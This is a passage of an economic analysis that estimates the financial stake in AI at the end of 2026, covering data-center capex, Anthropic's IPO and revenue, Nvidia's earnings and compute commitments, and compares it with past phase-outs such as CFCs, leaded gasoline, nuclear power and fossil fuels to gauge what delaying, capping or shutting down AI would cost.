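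No treaty requires any country to produce less oil, gas or coal. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target. In 2023 governments agreed for the first time to move away from fossil fuels in their energy systems, but set no schedule. At the climate talks in Türkiye in November 2026, a draft agreement did not mention fossil fuels, according to a headline in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026).

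Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, reports that demand for fossil fuels declines only slightly in four of the IEA's five scenarios. If governments carry out the policies they have announced, coal and oil use will peak around 2030, and the world will warm by about 2.5°C by 2100. The net-zero path requires oil and gas demand to fall by about 4 percent a year over the next decade, or about a third in total.

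### Buyouts, deadlines and the lack of a binding limit

| Case | Payment to owners | Time from decision to end | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British colonial slavery | £20 million, plus unpaid labor | 5 years | Most of the empire |
| British coal power | None for closing | 9 years | Every coal plant in the country |
| German lignite power | Up to €4.35 billion | Up to 18 years | Every lignite plant in the country |
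| Oil and gas worldwide | None | No end date | No binding limit on total production |

Germany's payments of €4.35 billion are less than 1 percent of one year's federal spending, while Britain's payment to the slaveholders was 40 percent of its government's annual spending. Germany also gave its companies many more years to earn money from their plants, which reduces the present value of what they lose, whereas Parliament gave the slaveholders only a short transition.

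Both governments had legal authority over everyone they needed to bind. Parliament could override the colonial assemblies, though it preferred to win them over with money. Nobody has that authority over the world's oil producers. If one country stops drilling, others can sell more to its former customers, so stopping may do little for the climate.

Other countries could pay a producer to stop, but the one serious attempt failed. In 2007 Ecuador offered not to extract the oil under part of Yasuní National Park if foreign donors gave it $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn from the oil. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, and the government allowed drilling. In 2023 Ecuadorians voted in a referendum to stop the drilling, without any payment from abroad.

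## The stake in AI at the end of 2026

The stake in AI is harder to measure than the value of the oil under Yasuní, which Ecuador's government could estimate from oil's market price. Much of the stake in AI is profit that companies hope to earn in the 2030s, and the industry is growing so fast that figures go out of date within months.

Most of the money passes through three kinds of business. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, train AI models and sell access to them. Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet, own data centers and rent out their computing power. Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips in those data centers. Some companies fit more than one description. Google develops its own models and chips, and Meta, which owns Facebook, builds data centers mainly for its own products.

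### Spending on data centers

According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The figure for Microsoft's share of that total comes from Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Company forecast for all of 2026 |
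|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of its capital spending, or about 65 percent, and much of the rest went to things like warehouses and delivery. Excluding Amazon's spending outside its cloud business, the four companies' total is about $183 billion. Even this overstates AI spending, because cloud data centers also store files and run ordinary websites. The companies don't report AI spending separately.

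Published totals also differ because some include finance leases, which are equipment rentals so long that accountants treat them as purchases, while others count only cash. Amazon's $78.7 billion includes these leases, but its $220 billion forecast is for cash alone. Other projects barely appear in the four companies' capex. Meta owns only 20 percent of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, so other investors are providing about $33 billion.

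In January the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by July they had raised that to at least $720 billion. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet also expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald guesses that the four will probably reach $1 trillion, which would require growth of about 37 percent. Supply also limits spending. Microsoft recently cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity.

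AI equipment wears out faster than a power plant. Alphabet spent about 65 percent of its infrastructure money in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If Alphabet stopped buying servers today, it would have written off most of the cost of the ones it has by 2030. A rule against building more would therefore strand less past investment than the total spent, especially if companies could still use their existing chips.

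### What customers pay now

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). These are booked sales from the prospectus, the document a company must publish before offering shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. That was 47 percent more than in the second quarter, when revenue had more than doubled. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi attributes the slower growth partly to stronger competing models and expects growth to pick up again.

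Run rates give a much larger figure than booked revenue for the same company. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its run rate had passed $47 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), but its booked revenue for the twelve months through June was less than $20 billion. Booked revenue for the twelve months through September was about $35 billion, while multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion.

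OpenAI has not published its accounts, but Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Recurring revenue is a kind of run rate, so the comparable figure for Anthropic is its $68 billion run rate, not the $33 billion. If the report is right, the two companies are about the same size by this measure.

Nvidia sells more in a quarter than either of them sells in a year. Its revenue for the three months ending October 25 was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. It expects about $130 billion in the following quarter, assuming no sales of data center computing chips to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

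Nvidia also makes most of the profit. Its net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in its third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Without a $2 billion charge for a program that matches donations, it would have made an operating profit in the third quarter too.

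Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge that involved no cash. The company had raised money by issuing notes that investors could convert into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat an increase in what a company owes as a loss.

### What companies hope to earn

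PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation investors gave it in May. That is roughly ten to thirteen times its revenue for the past twelve months. Anthropic would also have to keep 40 to 50 percent of its 2030 revenue after the direct costs of providing its service. PitchBook estimated that it was already keeping about 44 percent, so most of the doubt is about sales. The share price has risen since then, which implies even higher expectations.

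Amazon similarly thinks its cloud business could bring in $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. Part of that money would come from AI developers, so it can't simply be added to their forecasts.

The largest number in circulation is $40 trillion, which Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* describes as Anthropic's estimate of the economic value of work by "knowledge workers" worldwide in 2025. The company did not predict that it would earn this amount or call it the size of its market, though many investors will read it that way.

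Even if AI took over much of this work, developers would collect only a fraction of its value. If AI did a tenth of the work and customers paid a quarter of what that work had been worth, revenue would be $1 trillion a year, shared among all developers, and competition could push it lower. The $40 trillion is also a poor measure of what people would lose if governments restrained AI, because most of it presumably goes to people in wages now, and they would go on earning those wages without AI.

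### What investors think the companies are worth

On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier IPO. Trading began the next day, and reports of the company's value differed by almost half a trillion dollars.

*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at the end of the first day of trading at $1.27 trillion, while CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* puts it at $1.75 trillion. Both figures use the same share price, but the lower one counts only existing shares, about 13 billion. The higher one is the diluted value, which also counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive later, for a total of about 18 billion.

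| Date | Share price | Existing shares only | Diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | about $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| November 25, lowest price | $73.85 | just under $1 trillion | about $1.3 trillion |
| December 3, during trading | $122.18 | $1.63 trillion | about $2.2 trillion |

Mixing diluted and undiluted values can exaggerate a fall. On the first day, the shares closed 16 percent below their high. Cameron reports that the value briefly passed $2 trillion that day before falling to $1.27 trillion, an apparent drop of more than a third, but only the first figure is diluted.

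The diluted value better measures what people stand to lose, because employees would lose their options too. Their options let them buy shares for an average of $2.91 each, so an option is worth nearly as much as a share. The value of existing shares is more useful for comparisons with other listed companies, because newspapers usually report that figure.

The share price swung widely after the first day of trading, falling below $83 on November 24 and then rising by about two-thirds from its low in little more than a week, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. A new AI law or a bad quarter could cost shareholders a trillion dollars on paper without being very severe.

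OpenAI has no share price yet and now plans to go public in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's for the first time in May, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The $1.4 trillion figure was an asking price in a private negotiation.

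Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion on November 19, and about 93 percent of its revenue comes from data centers, so most of that value depends on AI. Its value also depends less on hopes of future growth than Anthropic's does. If Nvidia kept earning $65.3 billion a quarter forever, those profits would be worth about $2.6 trillion at a discount rate of 10 percent, or more than two-thirds of its market value. A few years of lower spending on data centers would undermine the assumption of steady profits.

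Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth roughly $6–7 trillion, depending on the figures used for Anthropic and OpenAI. This total excludes the value that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta get from AI, which nobody can separate precisely from the value of their large older businesses.

On October 29, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent, their worst day ever, and the company lost $500 billion in market value. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but profits were lower than analysts expected and growth in its search business had slowed. Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent that evening after it reported its own results, while Microsoft's had risen about 4 percent the day before. On the day Anthropic began trading, the main American share indexes fell to their lowest levels in seven months because of worries about AI.

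Alphabet lost $500 billion in value that week, and no government action caused the fall. If governments had announced a restriction at the same time, it would have been almost impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to it. Binder had trouble detecting the effect of regulation on share prices even in much calmer markets.

### One dollar counted several times

The changes in spending reported in the prospectus imply that Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or 56 cents for every dollar of revenue. If all 56 cents go to a cloud provider, and the provider spends half of that on Nvidia chips, Nvidia receives 28 cents. Nvidia spends about a quarter of its revenue on making and supplying its products, which would be about 7 of those 28 cents.

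| Company | Revenue it reports | What it pays the next company | What it keeps for wages, other costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.00 | $0.56 | $0.44 |
| Cloud provider | $0.56 | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| Nvidia | $0.28 | $0.07 | $0.21 |
| Nvidia's suppliers | $0.07 | – | $0.07 |
| Total | $1.91 | | $1.00 |

The four companies report $1.91 of revenue between them, but only $1 came from outside the group. In practice, the cloud provider buys the chips first and earns the money back over several years, so these amounts rarely fall in the same quarter, but the double counting still occurs.

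Capex also overlaps with revenue, so adding AI capex to Nvidia's revenue would count the same chips twice. In its latest quarter, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of products to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers. Most of that money also appears in the $210 billion of capex that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reported, though their quarter ended a few weeks earlier.

Market values are safer to add together because each company's profits are its own, but the companies own parts of one another. Amazon raised the value of an investment, apparently its stake in Anthropic, by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Adding Amazon's market value to Anthropic's counts that stake twice.

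Suppliers are also putting money into their own customers. Alongside its IPO, Anthropic planned to sell $26 billion of shares to business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some of that money will return to them as payment for chips and computing. The amount is small compared with what Anthropic has promised to spend, so it can't explain most of the demand. But sales financed by the supplier are weaker evidence of what outside customers want.

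Anthropic also gets nearly half of its revenue through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Google is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder, sales channel and competitor. A limit on Anthropic might send customers to Google's own models, but it would also cost Google some of the rent Anthropic pays and part of the value of its shares in Anthropic.

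### Promises to spend and borrowed money

Anthropic had committed itself to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases by November 10, nearly all for computing. That is about 25 times its revenue over the previous twelve months and nearly seven times the $132 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) lists the largest suppliers:

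| Supplier | Approximate commitment |
|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161 billion |
| Google | $121 billion |
| SpaceX's AI unit | up to $120.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion |

The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic may pay under agreements that don't name a fixed sum, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). These agreements include large purchases of chips from Google and AMD.

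But Anthropic has to pay only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion by the end of September 2027. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts the total due by 2030 at more than $450 billion, with about another $450 billion due by 2045. At a discount rate of 10 percent, all the payments together are worth roughly $500 billion today.

Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs until April 2036, whereas its SpaceX agreement ends in 2029 and will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A restriction in 2027 would therefore come when the SpaceX payments are highest, but early in the Amazon agreement.

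These commitments affect who would bear the loss from a restriction more than how large the loss would be. If a new law reduced Anthropic's sales, the company might still have to pay for the computing power it had reserved, and its shareholders would lose first. If Anthropic ran out of money, its suppliers would be left with data centers they had built for it. They could rent the data centers to someone else, but probably at a lower price if the law applied to every developer.

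The suppliers have also made large commitments. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and the latest increase was mostly for memory chips. Together with Anthropic's commitments, these come to about $2.4 trillion. But this total counts some equipment more than once, because a commitment from Anthropic to Google may be the reason for Google's commitment to a chip maker.

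The large technology companies used to pay for data centers out of their profits and had plenty left over. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209.1 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62.4 billion a year later. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow, so they had to use savings or find money elsewhere.

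Bondholders have supplied some of the money. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. That month it also put its Louisiana data center into a joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, and bond investors lent the venture most of its money.

Meta can repay its own bonds from its advertising business even if its AI products fail, but the lenders to the Louisiana project depend much more on one building and the rent Meta pays for it. Their position is closer to that of the lenders to the two abandoned reactors in Washington State, though Meta is financially far stronger than any customer those reactors had.

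### Who else depends on the spending

Anthropic's employees have the most concentrated stake outside its founders and large investors. At the offer price, their options and other share awards were worth close to $250 billion. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so that averages about $47 million each, although former employees own part of it. Cameron cites an estimate that as many as 2,800 people have holdings worth more than $10 million. Olson would expect a group like this to organize easily if it wanted to. But many employees joined because of Anthropic's safety promises, so they might not all use their money to oppose restraint.

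Ordinary savers have much smaller stakes, but there are many more of them. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to 20 percent of the shares in its IPO for individual investors. At the offer price, 20 percent would be worth about $16 billion. On December 21 the company will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange (CoinGape, *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21*, 2026), and funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares.

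Index and pension funds already own large amounts of Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Suppose a woman close to retirement has $100,000 in an index fund, and a quarter of the fund is in companies that depend on AI. If a restriction reduced the value of those companies by 20 percent, she would lose $5,000. She wouldn't hire a lobbyist over that amount, but it is far more than the $20 that Olson's citizens could ignore, and she might well blame the politicians who passed the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a related concern in October, warning that Anthropic's IPO could bring risk into the financial system.

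Electric utilities are building power plants and transmission lines to serve data centers. If the data centers closed or never opened, state regulators would have to decide who pays for this equipment, as they did with the canceled reactors, and some of the bill could go to households that had never used an AI model. A utility with growing demand from other customers would lose less, because it could sell them the power.

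Builders and equipment makers depend more on new projects than on finished ones. Alphabet's figures imply that it spent as much as $18 billion on data centers in the third quarter, not counting the machines inside them. Construction companies and electricians would lose that work quickly if spending stopped, and a completed data center needs few people to run it.

States and towns have a mixture of these interests. A data center can bring in a lot of property tax, but many states exempt its equipment from sales tax. Louisiana and Texas have construction jobs now, but the plants Meta intends to rent there will not be in use until 2028 or 2029. Officials in both states therefore have more to lose from a delay than if the buildings were finished.

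### How much AI spending adds to American growth

The official US accounts have no separate line for AI, so any estimate depends on what people count as AI. The four companies' capital spending was about $96 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. US GDP is roughly $8 trillion a quarter, so the increase equals about 1.2 percent of GDP.

The actual contribution to growth is smaller, because GDP counts only what a country produces. If Amazon buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but so do imports, which are subtracted when calculating GDP, so the purchase adds nothing directly to American GDP. If Amazon pays American workers to construct the building that houses the server, that work does count.

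If all four companies divided their spending as Alphabet does, and imported every server, only 35 percent of the increase would add to American output. That would reduce the contribution to about 0.4 percentage points. This figure omits spending by smaller cloud companies and the part of an imported server's price that pays for Nvidia's design work in California, but it includes some data centers abroad and some spending unrelated to AI. A range of about half a point to one point of growth over the year seems reasonable, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

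Growth depends on the change in spending, not its level. If the four companies spent $730 billion in 2027, about the same as in 2026, they would keep just as many builders and suppliers busy, but their contribution to growth would fall to zero. If they cut spending to $500 billion, they would reduce growth, though the fall in imports would offset part of the reduction.

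## The stakes side by side

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest about $730 billion in 2026, which is 2.2 percent of US GDP. CFC producers had sales of about $2.7 billion in 1988, or 0.05 percent of US GDP. The first share is about 43 times the second, but it measures investment and the second measures sales, so the ratio only suggests that AI is in a different class from anything governments have phased out before.

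### Six cases as shares of GDP

The official US series, FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, ends at $30.8 trillion in 2025. For 2026, Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) relays International Monetary Fund forecasts of $32.64 trillion for the United States and $128 trillion for the world. The US forecast implies growth of 6.0 percent before adjusting for inflation, close to the 6.2 percent annual rate for the third quarter in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). World GDP has grown by roughly $20 trillion since 2023, so it was about $108 trillion then.

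The divisions are in billions of dollars.

| Case | Year | Measure | Amount | Share of US or UK GDP | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1988 | Annual sales | $2.7 billion | 2.7 ÷ 5,236 = 0.05% | |
| CFCs | 1994 | American users' equipment | $135 billion | 135 ÷ 7,287 = 1.9% | |
| Leaded gasoline | 1977 | Annual sales of additive | at least $0.55 billion | 0.55 ÷ 2,082 = 0.03% | |
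| Nuclear power | 1984 | Accumulated investment | about $100 billion | 100 ÷ 4,038 = 2.5% | |
| Colonial slavery | 1833 | Official valuation of enslaved people | £45 million | | |
| Fossil fuels | 2026 | Annual investment | $1.2 trillion | | 1,200 ÷ 128,000 = 0.9% |
| Fossil fuels | 2018–2023 | Annual oil and gas revenue | $3.5 trillion | | 3,500 ÷ 108,000 = 3.2% |
| Fossil fuels | 2023 | Market value, private oil and gas companies | $6 trillion | | 6,000 ÷ 108,000 = 5.6% |
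| AI | 2026 | Run rate, Anthropic and OpenAI | $138 billion | 138 ÷ 32,640 = 0.4% | 138 ÷ 128,000 = 0.1% |
| AI | 2026 | Annual capex, four companies | $730 billion | 730 ÷ 32,640 = 2.2% | 730 ÷ 128,000 = 0.6% |
| AI | 2024 to September 2026 | Accumulated capex, four companies | about $1.2 trillion | 1,200 ÷ 32,640 = 3.7% | 1,200 ÷ 128,000 = 0.9% |
| AI | Late 2026 | Market value, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI | $6–7 trillion | 6,500 ÷ 32,640 = 20% | 6,500 ÷ 128,000 = 5% |

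The cell for slavery is blank because official British GDP figures do not go back to 1833. If GDP was between £300 million and £500 million, the valuation equaled 9 to 15 percent of it. As a share of GDP, that would put slavery well above nuclear power but below the market value of the three AI companies.

The Los Angeles Times did not say whether its $2.7 billion for CFCs was an American or a worldwide figure, but Du Pont's sales fit only a worldwide market. Dividing by US GDP therefore overstates the relative size of CFC sales. If the United States produced about a quarter of world output in 1988, as it does now, CFC sales were only about 0.013 percent of world GDP. Dividing AI capex by world GDP shrinks its share by a similar proportion, so the factor of 43 hardly changes.

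### Sales against sales, investment against investment

Anthropic and OpenAI together have a run rate equal to 0.4 percent of US GDP, about eight times the share for CFC sales and sixteen times the share for lead additives. Anthropic's booked revenue over the past twelve months was only about half its run rate. If the same is true of OpenAI, the two companies' share of GDP by booked revenue is only about four times the share for CFCs. However, these figures leave out what Google, Microsoft and Meta earn from AI.

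CFCs were an ingredient that refrigerator makers bought, so Nvidia's chips might be the closer equivalent. At the latest quarterly rate, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data center products a year, or 1.3 percent of US GDP, which is 25 times the share for CFCs. But people who bought refrigerators were already paying for the CFCs inside them, while data center owners are buying many of their chips in the hope of future revenue. The smaller factor is therefore a better guide to how much today's customers depend on AI.

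The gap is widest in market value. GM and Standard Oil sold the whole Ethyl Corporation for about $200 million in 1962, or 0.03 percent of that year's US GDP of $604 billion. Anthropic's existing shares were worth $1.63 trillion on December 3, 2026, or 5 percent of GDP, a share about 150 times as large.

Nuclear power comes far closer, but comparing it with AI requires a figure for accumulated AI investment. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' lifetime capex at more than $2 trillion, which includes warehouses and data centers from long before the AI boom. Counting only spending since 2024 excludes most of those older assets. His growth rates imply about $250 billion for 2024 and $114 billion for the third quarter of 2025, so all of 2025 probably came to around $400 billion. With the $515 billion spent in the first nine months of 2026, the total is about $1.2 trillion.

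AI spending equals 3.7 percent of US GDP, compared with 2.5 percent for nuclear power. The real gap is probably smaller, because utilities built their reactors over many years of high inflation, and a dollar spent in 1975 was a much larger share of that year's economy than of the economy in 1984. If utilities had spent the $100 billion evenly from 1975 to 1984, the yearly shares would fall from 0.59 percent to 0.25 percent and add up to 3.9 percent. The true total for nuclear power is probably lower than that, since spending rose over the period. Adding up yearly shares for AI still gives about 3.7 percent, because nearly all the spending is recent.

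By accumulated investment, nuclear power was at least about two-thirds the size of AI. Even counting all $2 trillion of lifetime capex, AI would be only about two and a half times as large as nuclear power. CFC and lead additive sales were a small fraction of AI sales, but those industries can't be compared with AI directly by investment because no sound figure exists for what the makers had invested in their plants.

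AI is being built faster, though. In 1982 utilities financed about $28 billion of new power plants of every kind, or 0.8 percent of GDP, compared with 2.2 percent for the AI companies. But a larger share of the AI money goes abroad. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that much AI investment went to imported goods. American companies built the reactors, so the two industries may have been closer in how much American work they supported than in total spending.

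How AI compares with fossil fuels depends almost entirely on the measure. Relative to the world economy, the three AI companies are worth about as much as all private oil and gas companies were in 2023. Annual AI capital spending is about 60 percent of what the world invests in fossil fuels each year. But oil and gas bring in about 25 times as much revenue as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Investors value AI like an industry the world already depends on, although most of the sales that would justify that valuation are still to come.

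### What three kinds of restraint would hit

The amount a restraint would destroy, or the exposed stake, depends on what the rule forbids, and none of these totals measures it. Governments or companies could delay new frontier models (the most capable at a given time) for two years while current ones stay on sale, permanently cap model capability, or shut down most AI computing.

| Asset | Two-year delay | Permanent cap | Shutdown |
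|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of present models | Continue | Continue, probably at lower prices | Mostly end |
| Profits from better models | Arrive later | Never arrive | Never arrive |
| Servers already bought | Lose some training work | Stay in use | Mostly stand idle |
| Data center buildings | Keep most of their value | Keep much of their value | Need other tenants |
| New orders for chips | Fall for a while | Fall toward replacement level | Nearly stop |

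A delay would mostly affect the developers' future profits. Their servers would keep aging, and a server that lasts six years loses a third of its working life if it stands idle for two. But developers could use many of the servers that train new models to run existing ones for customers. They would also have to keep paying for their contracts, even with no new model to train. At full capacity, Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX alone would cost about $74 billion over two years.

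A permanent cap would take away the growth that investors are paying for. Suppose it held a developer's sales at $100 billion a year, of which $20 billion was profit. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those profits would be worth $200 billion if they lasted forever. A company that investors had valued at $1.5 trillion would lose $1.3 trillion of that value while keeping all its customers and equipment.

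Chip makers would lose sales because their customers had been expanding so fast. A cloud provider that bought 100,000 servers in the first year, 200,000 in the second and 400,000 in the third owns 700,000. If each lasts six years, it needs only about 117,000 a year to maintain that number, 71 percent fewer than it bought in the third year. More people might start using the capped models, which would make the drop smaller.

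The cap could also help some companies. Developers would no longer have to pay for ever larger training runs to keep up with one another. A developer that was well behind could catch up with the leaders, who would not be allowed to pull ahead again. As with Du Pont and CFCs, an individual company's exposed stake could be negative, although competition among equally capable models would lower the prices all developers could charge.

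Shutting down most AI computing would strand equipment that companies have already paid for. If all four large companies divide their spending as Alphabet does, and write servers off evenly over six years, the servers they have bought since 2024 are still worth about $620 billion on their books. That is 1.9 percent of US GDP, the same share as the air conditioners and refrigerators that ran on CFCs. The CFC limits let people keep using those machines, but a shutdown would turn the servers off, and few buyers would want them if the rule applied everywhere.

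Lenders and landlords would lose more in a shutdown than in a delay, because AI developers could no longer pay them from current sales. Businesses that rely on AI would lose access to it immediately. Ordinary cloud computing could fill some of the data centers, but hardly all of them.

A fall in technology shares in November gave a rough indication of how investors would react to a much milder limit on computing. On November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in market value, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors feared that Democratic gains would slow the building of data centers. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the US computing capacity expected to open in 2028.

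The losses hit companies that a limit on computing would be expected to hurt. Nvidia's shares dropped 9 percent that day and those of its rival AMD 15 percent. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, lost 12 percent, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. But $2 trillion is too high an estimate of the exposed stake, because investors were also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and the election could affect company profits in ways unrelated to data centers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reports that the S&P 500, a much broader index, also fell 4.4 percent.

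### A two-year delay in numbers

A delay is the easiest of the three to calculate. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a company whose future profits all arrive two years late loses this share of its value:

**1 − 1/1.1² = 17.4%**

For a company worth $1.5 trillion, such as Anthropic at its offer price counting employees' options, the loss is about $260 billion, or 0.8 percent of US GDP.

Canceled reactors cost a similar share of GDP. Utilities spent about $10 billion on the reactors they had canceled by the end of 1982, or 0.3 percent of that year's GDP. By Patel's figures, they spent about $21 billion on six projects they gave up between 1984 and 1989, including $6 billion on two Tennessee Valley Authority reactors at Bellefonte in Alabama. Dividing each project's spending by the GDP of its own year adds 0.4 percent, for a total of 0.7 percent. Utilities had spent this money, while most of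 the $260 billion is profit that Anthropic's shareholders only hope to receive.

The $260 billion estimate of the loss is too high if present models stay on sale, because the formula treats the profits from those models as delayed too. If a third of the company's value came from present models and their sales continued as before, only the other $1 trillion would be delayed, and the loss would be $174 billion. The company could also save money by training fewer models during the delay.

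That figure is too low if competitors do not have to stop, because customers would switch to their newer models and some would never come back. If the company permanently lost a quarter of its later profits and received the rest two years late, its value would fall by $570 billion, from $1.5 trillion to $930 billion. Much of that would go to competitors, so the industry as a whole would lose far less. A developer therefore has good reason to fear a delay much more when its competitors are exempt.

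The formula delays costs as well as sales. But payments that a company has already promised to make for computing would still be due on their original dates, so a developer with many fixed contracts and little current profit would lose more than 17 percent.

The discount rate makes a large difference, and nobody can observe the rate that investors apply to AI companies. Investors usually demand a higher return from a risky business, and a higher rate makes waiting cost more.

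| Discount rate | Value lost in a two-year delay | Loss on $1.5 trillion | Loss on $750 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | $140 billion | $70 billion |
| 10% | 17.4% | $260 billion | $130 billion |
| 15% | 24.4% | $366 billion | $183 billion |
| 20% | 30.6% | $458 billion | $229 billion |

Each column keeps the company's starting value the same, so a higher rate means investors must be expecting larger profits later on.

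### If AI share prices halved

If AI share prices halved, the combined value of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI would fall from about 20 percent of US GDP to about 10 percent. Relative to the world economy, they would be worth less than half as much as private oil and gas companies were in 2023. Accumulated investment would not change, so by that measure AI would still be somewhat larger than nuclear power was. The comparison with CFC sales would not change at first either, because customers would still be buying the same services.

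If share prices halved, the loss from a two-year delay would depend on why they fell. If investors expected half the profits, the loss at a 10 percent discount rate would fall from $260 billion to $130 billion. Investors might instead expect the same profits and demand a higher return for the risk. For a company with steady profits, doubling the discount rate from 10 to 20 percent also halves the value, but a two-year delay would then cost $229 billion.

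The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports that seven large technology companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the month and a half to November 20. That is about 12 percent of US GDP, or fifteen times the $260 billion, although two of the seven, Apple and Tesla, are not mainly AI companies. Gupta's *Nvidia stock crash* reports that Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than 30 percent that month, even though its quarterly earnings beat expectations. One cause was the resignation of its longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, so the fall did not only reflect investors' views about restraint, or even about demand for AI.

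A lasting fall would eventually affect the other measures. Developers that depend on investors' money would have to order less computing, and the large technology companies have little free cash to make up the difference. Capital spending could then fall even if no restriction were imposed.

Households might also spend less. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter, while workers' total pay and benefits had risen only 0.9 percent over the past year after inflation. It suggests that richer households are probably spending some of their gains on shares. If the three AI companies lost half their value and shareholders cut their spending by 3 cents for every dollar lost, they would spend about $100 billion less a year, or 0.3 percent of US GDP. Part of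 that cut would come from foreign shareholders.

If governments restricted AI after such a fall, less market value would be left to destroy. But the servers, leases and loans from the boom years would remain, and their owners would have less money to absorb a loss.

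## AI money and AI restraint in 2026

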